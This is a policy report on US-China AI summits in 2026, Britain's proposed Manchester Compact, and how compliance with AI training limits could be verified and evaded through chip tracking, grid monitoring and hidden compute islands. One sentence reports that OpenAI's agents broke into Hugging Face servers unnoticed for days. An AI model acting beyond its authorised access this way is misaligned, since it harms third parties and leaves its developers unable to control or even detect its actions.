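According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), China and the United States held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, their presidents affirmed in Lima that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025.

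Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026.

| Summit | What they agreed about AI | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To launch talks between the governments | A statement by China's foreign ministry; remarks by American officials |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | Separate statements by the White House and China's State Council |
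| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Interviews with Trump and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |

This wording commits the two governments to talk, and neither would lose much by stopping. It doesn't limit how capable a model may be, give inspectors access or set a penalty.

In May Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models out of the hands of "non-state actors". As Fudan University points out, this focuses the talks on criminals and terrorists rather than on the two states' own conduct. It is a sensible place to start because both states gain from it, whichever payoff table they think applies.

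China also had a more immediate reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society writes that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos worried officials in Beijing. They feared that American companies might develop powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving its telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. But Lee says Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably pursue guardrails and faster development at the same time.

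Each side has tended to see the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent said the Americans could hold talks because "we are in the lead". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared it was losing. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found that even "strategic stability", the general phrase the presidents adopted in May, had different meanings in the two governments' accounts.

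The September statements are the closest the U.S. and China have come to a shared text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match almost word for word except that the American version says "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese one says "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about systems far beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the new AI safety channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

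A communication channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, even though it would not limit anyone's AI. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese government server in July instead of Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might well have taken it for an American attack. A quick call could have helped, although OpenAI did not know for several days that the agents were its own. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the two countries' first treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

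The November understandings are vaguer. Trump said that he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control.

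The military understanding is more specific. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by an AI is involved but has little control. The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI, and would not stop either country from building a superintelligence.

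Three days before the November meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Such controls may slow a rival, but they also weaken its incentive to keep an agreement, because a country that already cannot buy the best chips has less to lose if it is caught cheating. The United States could instead offer China access to some chips in return for compliance and withdraw it after a violation. China would then have more to lose by cheating, but its AI industry would also grow stronger in the meantime.

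Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The events of 2026 support her view, since the presidents readily agreed to measures that did not weaken either country's position in the AI race.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring more countries into an agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He called for nations to accept that people must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four guardrails of a proposed Manchester Compact:

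1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain hopes to conclude the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the group's December 2026 summit in Miami. The government is putting international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

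The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is its main advantage over a club of like-minded countries. It works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs the support of both powers. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on coverage by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that American reservations are the largest of these obstacles.

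The proposed compact sets no limit on superintelligence. Its first guardrail requires that people be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. That would amount to a limit if states took it literally, because nobody has yet shown that people could do this with a superintelligence. Governments are more likely to sign it as an aspiration and carry on as before. The third guardrail could do more, because its outside experts would raise the chance of detecting a broken promise. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help, but China would probably hesitate to show its best models to a body run by a close American ally.

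## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

The Manchester Compact would have governments promise that people can step in when an AI goes wrong. Two honest inspectors could visit the same laboratory and disagree about whether people there could do so. They would need to check a claim that is plainly true or false, such as "nobody at this site is training a model with more than 10^25 operations".

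In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose checking that nobody uses AI chips for a large training run. Ideally, governments would ban dangerous AI directly, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could not check such a ban at present because people understand the dangers too poorly. Testing finished models would not solve this problem. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same report, AI's capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

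Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives other examples of testable claims. One is that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones. Another is that the model running on them is the one that passed certain tests. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but its examples show how narrow a testable claim has to be. A state could also keep to such a claim while defeating its purpose, for instance by using chips that only run finished models to run thousands of agents that work on better training methods.

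### Inspectors, proofs and instruments

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to checking claims of compliance, one based on oversight, one on proof and one on infrastructure.

Oversight relies on people who can read a company's logs and documents, visit its buildings and question its staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Inspectors might also learn what a developer is planning, which no instrument can measure. But an inspector who can read training code can also copy the developer's ideas. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence out of a published assessment for fear of helping other developers, and it would have stronger reasons to keep its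 methods from Chinese officials.

A party that broke the agreement would show inspectors a compliant site and run the banned project somewhere else. It could also falsify its logs, but whoever wrote the false entries might become a whistleblower. Oversight is the most mature of the three approaches. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately if states granted access. In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence. Access for a rival government's inspectors would be much harder to negotiate.

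Proof-based methods let one side establish a fact about the other's secret data without seeing the data. Lawfare describes the basic arrangement. The United States could run an agreed program on its own private records, and China could be certain that the right program had run on the right records and given a valid result. For a training run, it might work like this:

1. The developer saves the training code, the data and a copy of the model at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each item, a short number that would change if anyone altered the item but does not reveal what is in it.
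2. The inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals and reports only whether it arrives at the next saved copy.

The inspectors learn that the run used the declared code and data, and how much computation it took, while the model stays secret. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, repeating 60 of them would expose the fraud with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A developer who wanted to cheat would therefore do better to report the declared run honestly and carry out the banned one on other chips, where it leaves no records to check.

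Both governments must also trust the computer that repeats the training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests building a data centre that each side can verify. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which Tsinghua University posted in August 2026, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. That is right for small computations, but a complete cryptographic proof of a frontier training run would take far more computing than the run itself. Repeating samples of the run is more practical, and Amodo is testing this on one rack of chips.

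Infrastructure-based methods track where chips are, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Training and running a model produce different patterns in a building's power use over time, and Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, found that instruments further up the electricity grid can detect the difference. An agreement could also limit the speed of the links between groups of chips, since chips that train one model together normally exchange data constantly.

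These measurements reveal almost nothing about the models, so states would accept them most readily. A cheat would try to keep some chips out of the count, or run meaningless calculations to disguise the pattern of activity that training produces. Satellites and electricity meters work today, but devices that record the traffic inside a data centre are still in trials, and many of the more advanced tools are not yet feasible.

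### Why inspectors would start with chips

War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs, calls a limit on the computing used for training the most straightforward to verify. One reason is that very few companies can make the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the technique for packaging them with memory. Only three firms make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip and track it to a registered site.

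Large sites are also conspicuous, mainly because of their cooling. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of tall cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. In one study, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

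Proposals differ widely on how large a training run an agreement should allow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Aguirre's proposal would ban only runs above 10^27. A lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

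### A secret run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a state has promised not to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, but secretly starts a training run of 10^26. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 32,000 chips would need 90 days to finish the run. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so together they would draw roughly 45 megawatts.

If the state put up a new building for them, satellite images would probably reveal it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, with computers that alone could draw 946 megawatts. 45 megawatts is less than a twentieth of that, so the easiest hiding place is inside a large data centre that inspectors already know about. Satellite images would show nothing new there, and the inspectors would need records,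 network measurements or an employee willing to talk.

The state could also hide a separate site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider one at the top of that range difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 chips could in principle run on the seabed. But the hardware needs frequent repairs during large training runs, so a disused mine with its own power supply would be much easier to use.

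If algorithms keep improving about sixfold a year, the power needed for the same capability will also fall from 45 megawatts to 7.5 in a year, which is below the limit for satellite detection. By Kaplan's account, a training run to match many of the 2026 Claude models would be even smaller.

Even without better algorithms, a cheat could do the run with only about 3,900 chips and 5.5 megawatts by spreading it over two years instead of 90 days. Parshall calculates that at today's rate of progress, no training run longer than about four and a half months is worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. If an agreement had slowed research and spending, the longest worthwhile run would be about two years. An agreement that slowed progress would therefore make slow, inconspicuous cheating more attractive.

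### Spreading the run over many sites

Chips that train one model together are usually in one building because they exchange data so often. Newer methods divide the work among separate groups of chips, called islands. Each island trains its own copy of the model for a while and then exchanges updates with the others over an ordinary network connection.

Parshall estimated how many sites in the United States could hide an island of 16 H100 chips, the largest group that could go unregistered under the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Such an island draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes, so it would stand out on a household meter. A careful cheat would hide it in a factory or office that uses at least five times as much power. About 235,000 American sites use that much power.

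Parshall's chips are about twice as fast as those in the example above, so a two-year run of 10^26 operations takes about 2,100 of them on 131 islands. A visit to a random one of the 235,000 sites has about one chance in 1,800 of finding an island. With 2,649 visits a year, or about 5,300 over the two years, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. A shorter run would not make the cheat harder to catch, because halving the time would double the number of islands needed.

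| Size of the secret run | Islands needed | Random inspections a year | If islands can also hide at much larger sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |

These numbers are manageable for a run of 10^26 operations, given that American workplace safety officials carry out about 30,000 inspections a year. But the table shows that smaller runs require many more visits. At a sixfold yearly improvement, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months, and inspectors would have to make nine times as many visits. With a limit of 10^24, a cheat would need only one or two islands, and no realistic number of random visits would find them.

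Inspectors could use electricity data to choose sites instead of picking them at random, since electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. At the peak, illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity leaving its substations with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Each island would also need repairs about once a year, so more people would have to know about it.

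Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the meter readings, that nobody generates power off the grid and that every visit to an island finds it. The first assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a rogue company, but much less so between rival states. The Chinese state owns the country's main power companies, so American inspectors would be relying on readings from the government they suspected. The method is therefore better for enforcing a national law than for checking whether a state is cheating.

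### Chips that nobody has registered

Tracking new chips from the factory doesn't locate those already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China without identifying an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. The 90-day run of 10^26 operations would use about 3% of that million.

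Smuggling could add to the number of untraced chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the American agency that enforces export controls as short of money and dependent on outdated technology as of July 2026. If every new chip is registered, untraced chips should matter less over time as they break down and fall behind newer ones. But that would take years, and better algorithms would meanwhile let each remaining chip do more.

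### What a count of chips misses

A research group can discover a better training method with only a few chips. If the method makes training ten times more efficient, it weakens a limit on computation as much as a tenfold increase in hidden chips would. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would therefore restrict dangerous research. To check compliance, inspectors would have to interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and keep track of where leading scientists work. These checks might reveal a large programme whose staff had stopped publishing, but probably not five people working quietly in a university department.

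An agreement that limits only training would leave another gap, because a company could use all its chips to run existing models as agents that do AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips do, so that auditors can see what share of computing goes into making AI more capable. In one of their examples, that share falls from 66% to 20% under an agreement. They consider the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, but think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. For a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000, nearly twice as many as the 90-day run needs. The scheme could therefore show whether the industry had slowed down overall, but a company could still hide a dangerous project within the error.

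Governments would also want to keep inspectors out of military sites. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. If an agreement exempted military data centres altogether, a state could move its largest project into one. A possible compromise would be to count the chips that go into a military site and cap the total, without observing what the chips do. The military could then use AI models in secret, but a cap of a few thousand chips would rule out a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. Neither government has shown any sign of accepting such a cap.

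### How soon it could work

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimated in 2025 that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which makes it more credible. That effort has barely begun. Amodo's trial uses one rack, which holds a few dozen chips, and the equipment would have to work on about a thousand times as many to cover the run in the example. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP.

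Most data centres were not built for verification, and neither side of an agreement would trust chips that the other had designed to monitor their own use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes adding recording devices to the network cables of existing data centres, which would avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. The paper is a working draft, but its approach is probably the most practical way to get some verification working in the 2020s.

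States could also start with cruder rules. Inspectors can easily tell whether a data centre is switched off, but it is hard to tell what a running chip is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that where inspectors cannot establish what some chips are being used for, the operator should turn them off and let the inspectors check that they stay off. A complete halt is easier to verify than a moderate limit, but much more expensive, because the same chips serve hospitals, banks and other AI users. Better verification tools would let governments agree to a moderate limit instead.

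### Whether partial verification is enough

No combination of these methods would catch every violation, but a state that weighs its chances will comply if the risk of being caught is high enough for the stakes. In the invented cases considered earlier, the risk needed was between 20% and 83%. Suppose satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret run. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. But a project in a mine with its own generator might evade both the satellites and the electricity records, which would reduce the chance to little more than the whistleblowers' 30%.

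Someone also has to act when a violation is suspected. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, observes that under earlier treaties, states tended not to demand inspections when a great power was protecting the suspect. It proposes a monitoring network that would combine electricity records, chip exports and data from cloud companies. An unusual reading would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. This is a good idea for small and medium-sized states. The United States or China could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but the refusal would warn the other country.

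According to War on the Rocks, negotiators in 1963 failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests and settled for a treaty that exempted underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. Governments could similarly begin by limiting very large training runs in known data centres, where they could check compliance reasonably well, and leave algorithms and small sites for later. Underground nuclear testing continued for decades under that treaty, and AI development would probably move into whatever an agreement left out. Unlike nuclear tests, secret training runs also become easier to hide each year.
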